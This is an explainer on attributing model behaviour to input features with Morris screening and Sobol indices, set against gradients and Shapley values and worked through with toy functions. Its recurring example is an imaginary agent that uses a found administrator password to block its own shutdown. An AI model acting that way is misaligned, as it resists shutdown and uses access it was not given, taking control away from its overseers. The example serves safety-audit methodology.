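# Morris Elementary Effects and Sobol Indices as Attributions of Model Behaviour to Input Features

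## What does it mean to attribute a model's behaviour to its inputs?

Feature attribution divides responsibility for a model's output among the parts of its input. If an image classifier labels a face as smiling, an attribution gives each region of the picture a number for how much it contributed to that label. Morris screening and Sobol indices are two ways to produce such numbers. They come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how the output of a model, usually a computer simulation, responds to its inputs. Both methods vary many inputs and record how the output changes, so they require only the model's outputs. Machine-learning researchers more often use the model's gradients (the rates at which the output changes with tiny changes in each input) or Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its contributors using a rule from game theory.

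### Features and behaviour scores

All these methods treat the model as a function *f* that turns a list of features into a single number, the behaviour score. A feature is an input, or part of one, that an investigator can vary separately from the rest. For example, in *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning*, Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2025) trained a network to recognise smiles in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 150,528 features. The score was the network's confidence that the face was smiling. Randomly changing every feature at once lowered the score for one photograph from 99% to 13%. The attribution problem is to find out which of those changes mattered.

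Investigators often use coarser features. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses regions of an image as features and alters them with masks. In text, the natural unit is the word. *SPEX* (2025) treats the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as six features, and masking "never" changes the sentence from praise to something close to a complaint. Whole documents can also serve as features.

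For safety questions, the convenient unit of input may be a segment of the prompt. For an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as e-mail or a command line, it may be a fact about the scenario, such as whether anyone is monitoring the agent. The score might then be the probability that a model refuses a request, or the share of runs in which an agent takes a harmful action.

Two attributions of the same model can disagree because they explain different behaviours. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods can each be described by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. They combined these choices in new ways to create more than 60 further methods.

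A black-box model is one that an investigator can query but whose internals and gradients are unavailable. (Some writers use the term more loosely, for any model too complex to understand even when its internals are available.) Most commercial language models are black boxes in the strict sense to people outside the company. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary interfaces give no access to gradients or to attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how a language model combines information from different words. Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026), in *SensX*, add that even a developer can face this problem with a system that chains several ready-made models, because it may have no unbroken path along which to compute a gradient from the final output back to the input. A company studying a single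 model of its own has the gradients, so it can't cite black-box access as a reason not to use them.

### One input or many

An attribution may concern one output or the model's overall behaviour. Machine learning researchers call the first kind "local" and the second "global". Covert and colleagues contrast the diagnosis of an individual patient with a model's behaviour across an entire dataset.

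Sensitivity analysts use "local" and "global" differently. They call an analysis local if it examines the surroundings of a single point, typically by varying one input at a time, and global if it varies all the inputs together over their full ranges. An investigator can therefore use a method that is global in this sense to produce an explanation that is local in the earlier sense, by taking one photograph and varying all its regions together over a wide range. Aggarwal and colleagues do this with Morris's method. When sensitivity analysts criticise "local" methods, they are objecting to the narrow neighbourhood, not to the study of single cases.

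### Baselines and perturbation distributions

To vary a feature, one needs another value to put in its place. One option is a baseline, a fixed reference input that represents the absence of the features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the gradient method Integrated Gradients, defines attribution relative to a baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan reason that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Their baseline for images is a black picture. For text, they use all-zero embedding vectors (the lists of numbers by which a network represents words), which they acknowledge do not correspond to any valid text. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) offers three replacements for a missing feature: the zero vector, a word outside the model's vocabulary, or the feature's average value in the training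 data.

The other solution is a perturbation distribution, a rule for drawing altered inputs at random. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, illustrate it with a small model of a river that may overflow a dyke. Each of the eight inputs has its own distribution. The dyke's height is equally likely to lie anywhere between 7 and 9 metres, while the length of the river stretch varies only between 4,990 and 5,010 metres. In their analysis, the length has no influence. But the formula for the water's height includes the length, and doubling it would raise the water by about 23%. The finding of no influence is therefore correct only for variations of up to ten metres either way.

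Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that the choice of background distribution defines the quantity the analysis estimates. Hydrologists can use measurements to set their ranges, but nobody has an equivalent for the space of possible prompts. Language models may also react to almost any change of wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore argues that the effect of a targeted edit, such as swapping the gender of a person in the prompt, means little until one compares it with the effect of edits that should make no difference.

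### Interactions

Suppose that two features A and B are each either absent (0) or present (1), and write *f*(1,0) for the score with A present and B absent. Their interaction is

*f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0).

The expression is easier to read when regrouped as [*f*(1,1) − *f*(0,1)] − [*f*(1,0) − *f*(0,0)]. The first bracket is the effect of adding A when B is present, and the second is the effect of adding A when B is absent. Swapping A and B does not change the result, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out. If the score is a sum of separate contributions, the brackets are equal and the interaction is zero. If the interaction is not zero, no such sum can reproduce the score, which *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) sets out formally. The interaction is thus the part of a joint effect that remains after subtracting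 the separate effects.

Three small functions make good test cases, because anyone can work out by hand what an attribution method returns for them.

| Function | Formula | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | A + B − AB | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | A + B − 2AB | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In each formula, the interaction is the coefficient of AB. AND behaves like a deposit box that needs two keys to open. OR describes a model that refuses any prompt containing either of two forbidden phrases, so adding the second phrase to the first changes nothing. XOR ("exclusive or") behaves like the two switches of a staircase light. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses XOR to argue that scores for single features can hide effects that a measure of interaction reveals. In work on language models, *Evaluating and Explaining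 Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines separate AND and OR interactions. For an input with only two features, both reduce to the expression above, with opposite signs.

Researchers commonly read a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. This works for AND and OR. It fits XOR poorly, because the interaction is negative even though the two features are hardly substitutes for each other, and it can fail altogether when there is a third feature. Suppose a score equals 1 when an odd number of three features are present. The interaction between the first two is −2 when the third is absent and +2 when it is present. If the third is present half the time, the average is zero, although changing any one feature always changes the score. Aghilar and colleagues prove that several established pairwise measures are exactly zero for every pair in this function,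 while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and so show pairwise interactions that do not exist. They demonstrate this failure on one minimal function and do not claim that it happens everywhere. Still, an interaction between two features means little unless we also state what values the remaining features took.

### An imaginary agent

A slightly larger example can carry the argument from here on. Imagine an agent that handles a company's e-mail and files, and three facts about its situation, each true or false. A: a message announces that the company will switch the agent off tonight. B: the agent has come across an administrator's password. C: its instructions stress that time is short. The unsafe action is to use the password to block the shutdown, and the probability of that action is

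0.02 + 0.06C + 0.80AB.

The agent misbehaves in 2% of runs when none of the three facts is present. Time pressure alone raises this to 8%. The announcement or the password alone leaves it at 2%, but the two together raise it to 82%, or to 88% with time pressure as well. The interaction between the announcement and the password is 0.80, and neither has any effect without the other.

In the ordinary situation, A and B are absent. To compute the gradient there, we treat each fact as a variable that can take any value between 0 and 1. The derivatives with respect to A and B are 0.80B and 0.80A, which are both zero because A and B are zero. The derivative with respect to C is 0.06. An auditor who relied on these numbers would report time pressure as the only concern and miss the combination of A and B that makes the agent dangerous. The objection that needs testing is that gradients miss features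 that act only jointly, while methods that vary many inputs at once do not.

This complaint proves less than it seems, because switching on one fact at a time from the same starting point, without computing a gradient, would give the same ranking. The problem comes at least partly from the choice of starting point and from changing only one feature. Where A and B are both present, the gradient is 0.80 for each. Integrated Gradients also collects gradients along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so a feature whose gradient is zero at one end can still receive credit. Still, Sundararajan and colleagues write in their conclusion that they have "not addressed the interactions between the input features".

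Starting from the dangerous scenario, where all three facts are present and the output is 0.88, also causes a problem. Removing one fact at a time, and restoring it before removing the next, lowers the output by 0.80 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.06 for C. These drops add up to 1.66, which is more than the 0.86 difference between this scenario and the empty one, because the sum counts the joint effect of A and B twice. Any method that gives each feature one number needs a rule for sharing that 0.80 between A and B, and the Shapley value is one such rule.

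### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model's output really depends on, which is different from how plausible the attribution looks. Aggarwal and colleagues recall that networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs turned out to rely on spurious details of the images instead of the disease. A faithful attribution for such a network would highlight those details, and a radiologist would find it absurd. Sundararajan and colleagues found a milder example in a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. Its attributions identified the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. This looks wrong, but it may well accurately reflect a mistake in the network.

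This makes faithfulness hard to measure. One test is to alter the features that an attribution ranks highest and see how far the score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score could drop simply because the altered images may look like nothing the network met in training. They could think of no empirical test that would distinguish the effects of altering the data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) observe in *Position Paper* that machine learning has no definition of ground-truth feature importance.

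Knowing the imaginary agent's true formula does not fully remove the problem. In an office where shutdown announcements and stray passwords never occur together, time pressure (C) is the only one of the three facts that changes the agent's behaviour, so an attribution that ranks C first is faithful to that office. If the other two facts occur together in a quarter of cases, the same ranking is badly wrong. An attribution can be faithful only relative to a baseline or a perturbation distribution, and the result of a safety audit may depend on whether it considers situations that usually arise or situations that could arise.

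### Where sensitivity analysis comes from

Statisticians and engineers worked on such problems long before anyone trained a deep network. In *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) suggest 1905 as a starting date, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association between two variables with a nonlinear relationship. Ronald Fisher worked out the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s, and factorial designs, which vary several factors together to expose their interactions, became widespread in the 1950s. These techniques were used for laboratory and field experiments, where every trial was costly and noisy.

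The subject took its present form in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers allowed scientists to run the experiments on simulations. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021) note in *The future of sensitivity analysis* that a simulation typically returns the identical result when one repeats a run with the same inputs. This matters for anyone who wants to apply the methods to language models, because a model that samples its answers can return different ones for the same input.

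The first approach was to compute derivatives at one nominal setting, in effect the gradient of the simulation. Global methods followed from the late 1980s, with Max Morris's screening method in 1991 and the indices of the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' in 1993. Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)*, say the problem behind Sobol's work was to find how much of the uncertainty in a model's output each uncertain input causes. According to Tarantola and colleagues, local approaches still dominate in practically every discipline, and in operations research analysts mostly change one factor at a time, which hides factors that alter the best solution only when they change together. The same problem arises with A and B in the imaginary agent.

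Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that the machine-learning community developed its methods largely on its own, without crediting earlier work in that field. Their best example is the functional ANOVA, which splits a function into single-feature effects and interactions. It goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding and underlies the Sobol indices, but many who use it in machine learning do not know of its roots in sensitivity analysis. Scholbeck and colleagues also find that "ablation analysis", which changes a learning algorithm's settings step by step, closely resembles the one-at-a-time methods of sensitivity analysis. The neglect arose partly because the sensitivity analysis literature is scattered across many disciplines and hard for outsiders to see. It was not total, as Scholbeck and colleagues list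 several studies that had already applied Morris's method or Sobol indices to trained models.

They argue that the older and newer methods are related and that the older work deserves credit, but they include no experiment in which the older methods explain a neural network better than the newer ones. They also note that the older methods are harder to apply to machine learning. A physical simulation can usually accept any combination of inputs, whereas the features in a machine-learning dataset depend on one another, so varying them freely soon produces inputs unlike anything the model has learned from. But they point to a useful practice that machine learning lacked. Sensitivity analysts commonly start with a screening method that needs few model runs, such as Morris's, to find the inputs that matter, and only then compute Sobol indices, which need many more.

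## How does Morris screening work, and what does it say about interactions?

Morris screening changes one feature at a time, starting from many randomly chosen points, so an effect that is absent at one starting point can still appear at another. Morris (1991) proposed the method in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* for deterministic computer models that have many inputs and are too complicated to analyse mathematically. The analyst doesn't have to assume that only a few inputs matter, that the output always moves in one direction as an input grows, or that a simple polynomial approximates the model.

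### The design, step by step

The investigator first rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and gives it *p* evenly spaced values, called levels. With *p* = 4, the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For the dyke in the river model, these are heights of 7, 7.67, 8.33 and 9 metres. All the combinations of the features' levels form a grid.

Next, the investigator fixes a step size Δ, a multiple of the distance between neighbouring levels. A convenient choice is an even *p* and Δ = *p*/[2(*p* − 1)], which gives 2/3 for four levels. Each level then has exactly one partner at that distance (0 pairs with 2/3, and 1/3 with 1), so the design samples all levels with equal probability.

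The investigator now picks a random point on the grid and runs the model there. One feature, also picked at random, moves up or down by Δ, and the investigator runs the model again. A second feature moves from this new point, then a third, until every feature has moved once. Such a path is a trajectory, and each step along it yields one elementary effect:

EE*ᵢ* = [*f*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ* + Δ, …, *x_d*) − *f*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ*, …, *x_d*)] / Δ

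An elementary effect is the change in the behaviour score divided by the size of the step. If the feature moved down, the investigator reverses the subtraction, so that the result is always the effect of increasing the feature.

The three facts about the imaginary agent are either true or false, so *p* = 2 and Δ = 1. Suppose a trajectory starts with only the password (B) present, where the agent misbehaves in 2% of runs. Adding the shutdown announcement (A) raises this to 82%, an elementary effect of 0.80. Adding time pressure (C) raises it to 88%, an effect of 0.06. Removing the password lowers it to 8%, so B's effect is also 0.80. A second trajectory might start with only A and C present, where the agent misbehaves in 8% of runs. Removing A changes nothing, and neither does adding B afterwards, but removing C lowers the rate to 2%. The effects of A, B and C on this trajectory are therefore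 0, 0 and 0.06.

Each run in the middle of a trajectory is both the end of one step and the beginning of the next. A trajectory through *d* features therefore needs *d* + 1 runs, and *r* trajectories need *r*(*d* + 1). Measuring every effect with its own pair of runs would take 2*rd* runs. The saving is worthless for the agent, because ten trajectories take 40 runs and there are only eight different scenarios. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are over a million scenarios, but ten trajectories take 210 runs.

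Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, give 10 to 50 as the usual number of trajectories. They note that a few random trajectories may leave parts of the grid unexplored. They therefore generate 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and run the model only on the ten or so that lie farthest apart. Choosing these takes some arithmetic but no additional model runs.

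### From elementary effects to μ, μ* and σ

Morris summarised each feature's elementary effects by their mean, μ, which measures the feature's overall influence, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the effects vary between starting points.

The mean, μ, can hide a feature's importance when its effects have opposite signs. In the XOR function, adding A raises the score by 1 when B is absent and lowers it by 1 when B is present, so μ is zero even though A always affects the score. Morris proposed reading μ and σ together, since a large σ reveals the cancellation. Campolongo and colleagues found this impractical for models with many inputs and several outputs, and in 2007 they added μ*, the mean of the absolute values of the elementary effects. They tested it on a standard twelve-input function whose positive and negative effects cancel. With 130 runs, μ was about zero for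 most inputs, while μ* separated the important ones from the rest.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, but μ comes from the same runs, so an investigator can report it alongside μ*. If μ is as large as μ* in magnitude, increasing the feature always moves the score in the same direction. A μ near zero with a large μ* means that the direction changes across the input space.

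The table gives the exact values for the agent and the test functions when every feature is equally likely to be present or absent. The last row is the function from the previous section that equals 1 when an odd number of its three features are present.

| Feature | Elementary effects | μ | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, A or B | 0 or 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agent, C | always 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
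| AND, either feature | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| OR, either feature | 1 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| XOR, either feature | 1 or −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd number of three, any feature | 1 or −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the agent, Morris screening reverses the ranking the gradient gave in the ordinary situation. The announcement and the password rank far above time pressure, and their large σ shows that their effects depend on the other inputs. These values are averages over all eight scenarios, which a small sample only approximates. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, give the standard error of the mean effect as σ/√*r*, which is about 0.13 for A with ten trajectories.

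AND and OR have identical rows, so none of the three statistics can distinguish a model that acts only when two conditions are both met from one that acts when either is met. A safety team would respond to these models differently, because removing either condition prevents the behaviour in the first model, while both must be removed in the second.

The last row is more encouraging because σ reflects the full three-way effect in this function. Pairwise measures can miss that effect, but σ does not depend on pairs.

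A scheme with only two starting points needs fewer runs, 2*d* + 2 in total. Borgonovo and Rabitti, in *Screening*, link the effects of one-at-a-time changes from a base case to the effects of changes in the opposite direction from the case in which every input has changed. The difference between a feature's two effects is the sum of all its interactions over the change from one case to the other. In the agent example, the effect of A is 0 starting from the empty scenario and 0.80 starting from the full one, and the difference of 0.80 is its interaction with B. In the odd-number function, however, each feature has an effect of +1 at both starting points, so the difference is zero and the scheme misses the interaction. Random starting points avoid this problem, although they can still miss a combination that rarely occurs.

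### Reading the plot

Analysts usually plot μ* on the horizontal axis and σ on the vertical axis, with one point per feature. Features near the origin have little influence. Features far to the right but close to the horizontal axis have a large effect that is nearly the same everywhere. Features high on the plot have effects that vary, because of curvature, interactions or both.

Iooss and Lemaître applied this to the river model with five trajectories, which for eight inputs means 45 runs. For the height of the overflow in metres, five inputs mattered and every σ was much smaller than its μ*, so the effects were roughly linear and separate. For the cost in euros, which includes a charge of one million if the river tops the dyke, σ was about as large as μ* for four inputs, including the flow rate and the dyke's height. Both outputs came from the same river model, but the cost rises along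 a curve as the water nears the top of the dyke and then levels off, so the effect of one input depends on the water level that the others produce. An auditor who replaced the probability that a model refuses with a yes-or-no verdict could create interactions in a similar way, because a change would then count only if it changed the verdict.

Even a smooth change of scale can create or remove an interaction. Time pressure adds 0.06 to the agent's probability of misbehaving in every scenario, so its σ is zero. Many analyses of language models instead use log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement). On that scale, time pressure adds 1.45 when the probability would otherwise be 2%, but only 0.48 when it would otherwise be 82%. Its σ is then well above zero, although the agent behaves the same.

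### Curvature or interaction?

The main weakness of σ is that it doesn't distinguish nonlinear effects from interactions. Consider a model with one feature *x* and the score 3(*x* − ½)², which is high at both ends of the range and low in the middle. On the four-level grid, the step from 0 to 2/3 has an elementary effect of −1 and the step from 1/3 to 1 has an effect of +1. This gives μ = 0 and μ* = σ = 1, the same values as for XOR, even though there is no second feature to interact with. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) confirms that these statistics cannot separate the two. It still considers it useful to divide features into those with a small σ and those with a large σ, since whoever later builds a simplified model can treat the features with a small σ as linear.

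Morris's σ does not identify which other features a given feature interacts with. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) calls σ "only one lumped measure" of a feature's nonlinearities and interactions.

Francom and Nachtsheim illustrate both limits. They applied Morris screening to a ten-input model of the strength of materials, using four trajectories and 44 runs. Input 6 had a high mean and a high spread, as did input 3 to a lesser degree. They concluded that input 6 takes part in an interaction and that input 3 may do so too, but by their own description of the method, the 44 runs could not establish this. A separate analysis based on 1,000 runs confirmed an interaction between inputs 3 and 6, which accounted for 6% of the output's variance. It also showed that input 6 has a curved effect of its own.

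They also tried a design from classical experimental statistics, which identified the interaction between inputs 3 and 6 with only 25 runs. This worked because the design fits a polynomial with single-feature, squared and pairwise terms, and assumes that few of them matter. Morris's design avoids such assumptions but gives a less specific answer. Which design is better for a language model depends on whether the model's behaviour is close to a sum of single-feature and pairwise effects.

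When a feature has only two levels, σ is unambiguous. The feature's effect cannot be curved, because its only possible step is from 0 to 1. Its elementary effect is *f* with the feature present minus *f* with the feature absent, and this difference can vary only if other features change it, that is, if they interact with it. A σ above zero therefore means that the feature interacts with at least one other, and a σ of exactly zero over all scenarios means that it interacts with none. Francom and Nachtsheim count the inability to detect curvature as a disadvantage of traditional two-level designs, but this does not apply to a fact that is either in the prompt or not, because such a fact has only two levels.

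The exception holds only if each word has two levels and repeating a run gives the same score. A word has two levels if the investigator removes it by replacing it with a fixed baseline. If the replacement is a different random word each time, the word has many levels, and σ may reflect only the differences between replacements. A model that samples its answers violates the second condition, because chance alone makes the elementary effects differ. Campolongo and colleagues had a related problem with a simulation of atmospheric chemistry that contained random elements, and they used the average of 1,000 simulations as the output of each run.

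With two-level features, the investigator may be able to identify the partner from the runs. The investigator knows the value of every feature at each step and can check whether A's effect is 0.80 when B is present and only then. An unrelated feature that is present half the time has a 1 in 512 chance of matching that pattern, or its mirror image, in all ten trajectories. With four trajectories the chance is 1 in 8, so among dozens of features, several unrelated ones would match. The check is also much harder when A has more than one partner.

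### Moving features in groups

Ten trajectories for a 600-word prompt would need 6,010 runs. Grouping the words into 30 sentences and changing each sentence as a whole reduces this to 310. Campolongo and colleagues developed this extension, in which the number of runs depends on the number of groups instead of the number of features. It requires μ* because some members of a group may move up while others move down, which makes the sign of the group's effect meaningless. In *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI*, van Stein, Raponi and colleagues (2022) recommend grouping inputs that belong to the same component of a model or probably behave alike.

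In one test, Campolongo and colleagues split nine inputs into three groups, each with a mix of important and unimportant inputs. Screening with ten trajectories correctly showed that the groups were similarly important, but ranked two of them in the wrong order.

Grouping can also hide a feature's effect completely. If A and B of the XOR function form one group, they switch together and the score never changes, so the group's μ* is 0 although each feature alone has a μ* of 1. Taking absolute values doesn't prevent this, because the changes cancel inside the model before the effect is computed. Something similar may occur in "Her acting never fails to impress", where deleting "never" reverses the meaning but deleting "never fails" largely preserves it. A small μ* for a group is therefore a weaker reason to discard its members than a small μ* for each of them.

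### Only for discarding features, or also for ranking them?

Researchers agree that μ* can identify features to discard. In the atmospheric chemistry model, Campolongo and colleagues screened 56 inputs with 570 runs and picked out the 14 that mattered least across five outputs. They then ran a variance-based analysis, in which those 14 together accounted for less than 1% of the variance of every output. The documentation of *Morris Sensitivity Analysis* in InterpretML, a library for explaining machine-learning models, also presents the method as a quick way to choose inputs for further study. Aggarwal and colleagues went further by basing their SensX explanations on Morris's method, because an explanation must also identify which of the remaining features matter most.

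Campolongo and colleagues claim that μ* is enough for a reliable ranking. The evidence is mostly comparisons with the total index, the Sobol measure that counts all of a feature's interactions. *Sensitivity analysis using Morris* (Paleari, Movedi and colleagues, 2021) compared Morris screening with a variance-based method on three models of rice growth. For the parameters that govern growth, the two rankings agreed at the 0.05 significance level. For those that govern the timing of the plant's development, the rankings agreed at that level in one model and only at the 0.10 level in the other two. Morris screening needed less than 3% as many runs as the variance-based method. *Comparison of sensitivity analysis techniques* (Confalonieri, Bellocchi and colleagues) also obtained comparable rankings with a different rice model.

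These results support using μ* to rank features roughly. Significant agreement between two rankings shows only that they are related, not that they put the same feature first. Paleari and colleagues also found no linear relation between μ* and the total indices, so a feature with twice the μ* of another doesn't necessarily have twice the total index.

Features that act only in rare combinations are the most likely to be misranked by μ*. Suppose an agent's probability of a harmful action rises by 0.80 when four conditions hold together, and by 0.12 whenever a fifth condition holds. Each of the first four has an effect only when the other three are present, which happens one time in eight if each condition is present half the time. Each therefore has a μ* of 0.10, just below the fifth condition's 0.12. A measure based on squared effects, such as the total index, would reverse the order, because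 squaring gives more weight to effects that are rare but large. The μ*–σ plot would also distinguish the four conditions from the fifth, since each of the four has a σ of 0.26 and the fifth has a σ of zero.

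## How do Sobol indices divide a model's variance among its inputs?

Sobol indices measure a feature's importance by its share of the variance in the behaviour score, where variance is the average squared distance between the score and its mean. The investigator varies the features at random and works out how much of the score's variance comes from each feature and each combination of features.

For the imaginary agent, suppose each of the three facts is present half the time, independently of the others. Across the eight scenarios, the probability of the unsafe action has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1209. Nearly all of this variance must come from the announcement (A) and the password (B), but since they act only together, it isn't obvious how much to attribute to each.

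### Splitting the function into terms

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes the score as a constant plus one term for each feature, each pair, each triple and so on. With three features this gives

*f* = *f*₀ + *f_A* + *f_B* + *f_C* + *f_AB* + *f_AC* + *f_BC* + *f_ABC*.

*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) obtains every term by averaging. The constant *f*₀ is the mean score over all scenarios. The term *f_A* is the mean score over the scenarios that share a given value of A, minus *f*₀. The term *f_AB* is the mean score for given values of A and B, minus *f*₀, *f_A* and *f_B*. Terms for larger combinations follow the same pattern.

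The agent's mean score is 0.45 when the announcement is present and 0.05 when it is absent. Subtracting 0.25 gives *f_A* values of +0.20 and −0.20, and *f_B* has the same two values. Time pressure (C) moves the mean only between 0.22 and 0.28, so *f_C* is ±0.03. When A and B are both present, the mean is 0.85. The constant and the two single-feature terms account for 0.65 of this, which leaves *f_AB* = +0.20. *f_AB* is also +0.20 when both are absent, and −0.20 when only one is present. All the other terms are zero. In the most dangerous scenario, the terms add up to the agent's score, 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.88.

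The announcement has a term of its own, even though it does nothing without the password, because *f_A* averages over the password, which is present in half the scenarios. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the decomposition, which sets the remaining features to a baseline instead of averaging over them. If the baseline is the ordinary situation with no facts present, this version returns the agent's original formula, 0.02 + 0.06C + 0.80AB, in which A and B have no separate terms. Both versions reproduce the score exactly, but Sobol indices use the averaged one because its terms are uncorrelated.

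### Why the variances add up

Each term averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever the values of the others. For example, when A is present, *f_AB* is +0.20 if B is present and −0.20 if B is absent, and B is equally likely to be present or absent.

Any two different terms are uncorrelated because their product averages to zero. At least one of them contains a feature that the other lacks. For *f_A* and *f_AB*, that feature is B. When A is fixed, *f_A* is constant and *f_AB* averages to zero over B, so their product also averages to zero. The same argument works for every other pair.

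The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances, and here the covariances are zero. The agent's variance therefore splits into

0.1209 = 0.0400 (A) + 0.0400 (B) + 0.0009 (C) + 0.0400 (AB).

The argument requires independent features, because B must have the same distribution whatever the value of A. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the split fails when features depend on one another, which a later section covers. Jansen (1999), in *Analysis of variance designs for model output*, points out that the terms themselves don't have to be independent. The agent's *f_AB* always equals *f_A* times *f_B* divided by 0.20, so the first two terms determine the third, but the variances of the three terms still add.

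### First-order, second-order and total indices

Dividing each part by the total variance gives the Sobol indices. A feature's first-order index is its own term's share of the variance, and a pair's second-order index is the share from the pair's term. The agent's first-order indices are 0.331 for A, 0.331 for B and 0.007 for C, and the second-order index of A and B is 0.331. These shares sum to 1, apart from rounding.

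A model with *d* features has 2*ᵈ* − 1 such indices, which is over a million for 20 features. Iooss and Lemaître advise against estimating any above second order. The total index, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996, removes the need to list them all. It is the sum of every share that involves a given feature, alone or in interactions. For A this is 0.331 + 0.331 = 0.662, and B has the same total. C has no interactions, so its total index is also 0.007.

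The agent's three total indices sum to 1.33 because the interaction between A and B is included in both of their indices. A three-way interaction would be counted three times. The excess over 1 roughly measures how much of the behaviour comes from interactions. Because of this overlap, total indices are not portions of a whole. The table gives exact values for the case where every feature is present half the time.

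| Function | Variance | First-order index of A | Second-order index of AB | Total index of A | Sum of total indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.1209 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.662 | 1.331 |
| AND | 3/16 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| OR | 3/16 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| XOR | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Odd number of three | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

First-order indices alone are not enough. In XOR, changing either feature always changes the score, yet each feature's first-order index is zero. In the odd-number function, the second-order indices are zero too, and only the total indices show that the features matter. AND and OR have identical rows, as they did in Morris screening, because squaring removes the sign of the interaction. Before squaring, the interaction term *f_AB* is +1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR when both features are present.

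In a chemical example from Sobol′, the inputs are the amounts of two elements. Each may have a small first-order index while the pair has a large index, which suggests that compounds containing both elements are important. He warns that ranking inputs by first-order indices is not enough when those indices sum to much less than 1. In his numerical example, a product of eight factors, they sum to about 0.78. The two important inputs have a second-order index of 0.110. The twelve pairs that combine an important input with an unimportant one have indices of only 0.007 each, but together they account for another 0.084, which a search for one or two large interactions would miss.

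The first-order index also depends on how often the features occur. If the two features of AND are each present 10% of the time instead of 50%, their first-order indices fall from 0.33 to 0.09 and the interaction's share rises to 0.82. The function hasn't changed, but adding one feature now usually has no effect on the output because the other is absent.

### What the indices mean in practice

A feature's first-order index is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if an investigator learned or fixed that feature's value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the investigator learned or fixed the values of all the other features.

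An input's first-order share is an average reduction in variance, so learning a particular value of the input can still raise the variance. If an investigator learns that the announcement is absent, they can predict the agent almost perfectly, and the variance drops from 0.1209 to 0.0009. If they learn that it is present, the variance rises to 0.1609, because everything then depends on the password. The average of these two variances is 0.0809, a reduction of 0.04, which is A's first-order share.

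A small total index justifies ignoring a feature. Suppose an investigator replaces the full model with one that fixes a feature at a randomly chosen value. Sobol′ proves that the mean squared error, as a share of the variance, has at least a 50% chance of being below three times the feature's total index. Leaving time pressure out of the agent's scenarios produces an error of 1.5% of the variance, about twice time pressure's total index.

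The same definitions apply to groups of features, and Sobol indices avoid the problem that grouped Morris screening has with the XOR function. To calculate the total index of A and B as a group, one redraws both features independently, so sometimes only one of them changes. The group's total index is correctly 1.

A Sobol index gives only an input's share of the variance, which can be misleading. If the agent could never obtain the password, time pressure would be the only remaining source of variance and its index would rise from 0.007 to 1, although it would still raise the probability of misbehaviour by only six percentage points. A safety audit that reports Sobol indices without the variance could therefore make a small influence look decisive. Morris's statistics avoid this problem because they keep the units of the score.

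### Estimating the indices

One can calculate everything exactly for the agent's eight scenarios, but larger models require sampling. The obvious method follows the definition of the index. It fixes one feature at a value, averages the score over many settings of the others, and repeats this for other values. gsa-module's *Sobol’ Sensitivity Indices*, a page of software documentation, says these nested loops take 2*dN*² runs for *d* features and samples of size *N*. For 20 features and *N* = 1,000, that is 40 million runs. Sobol′ regarded the definition of the indices as more or less evident and called the algorithm that avoids these nested loops the main breakthrough.

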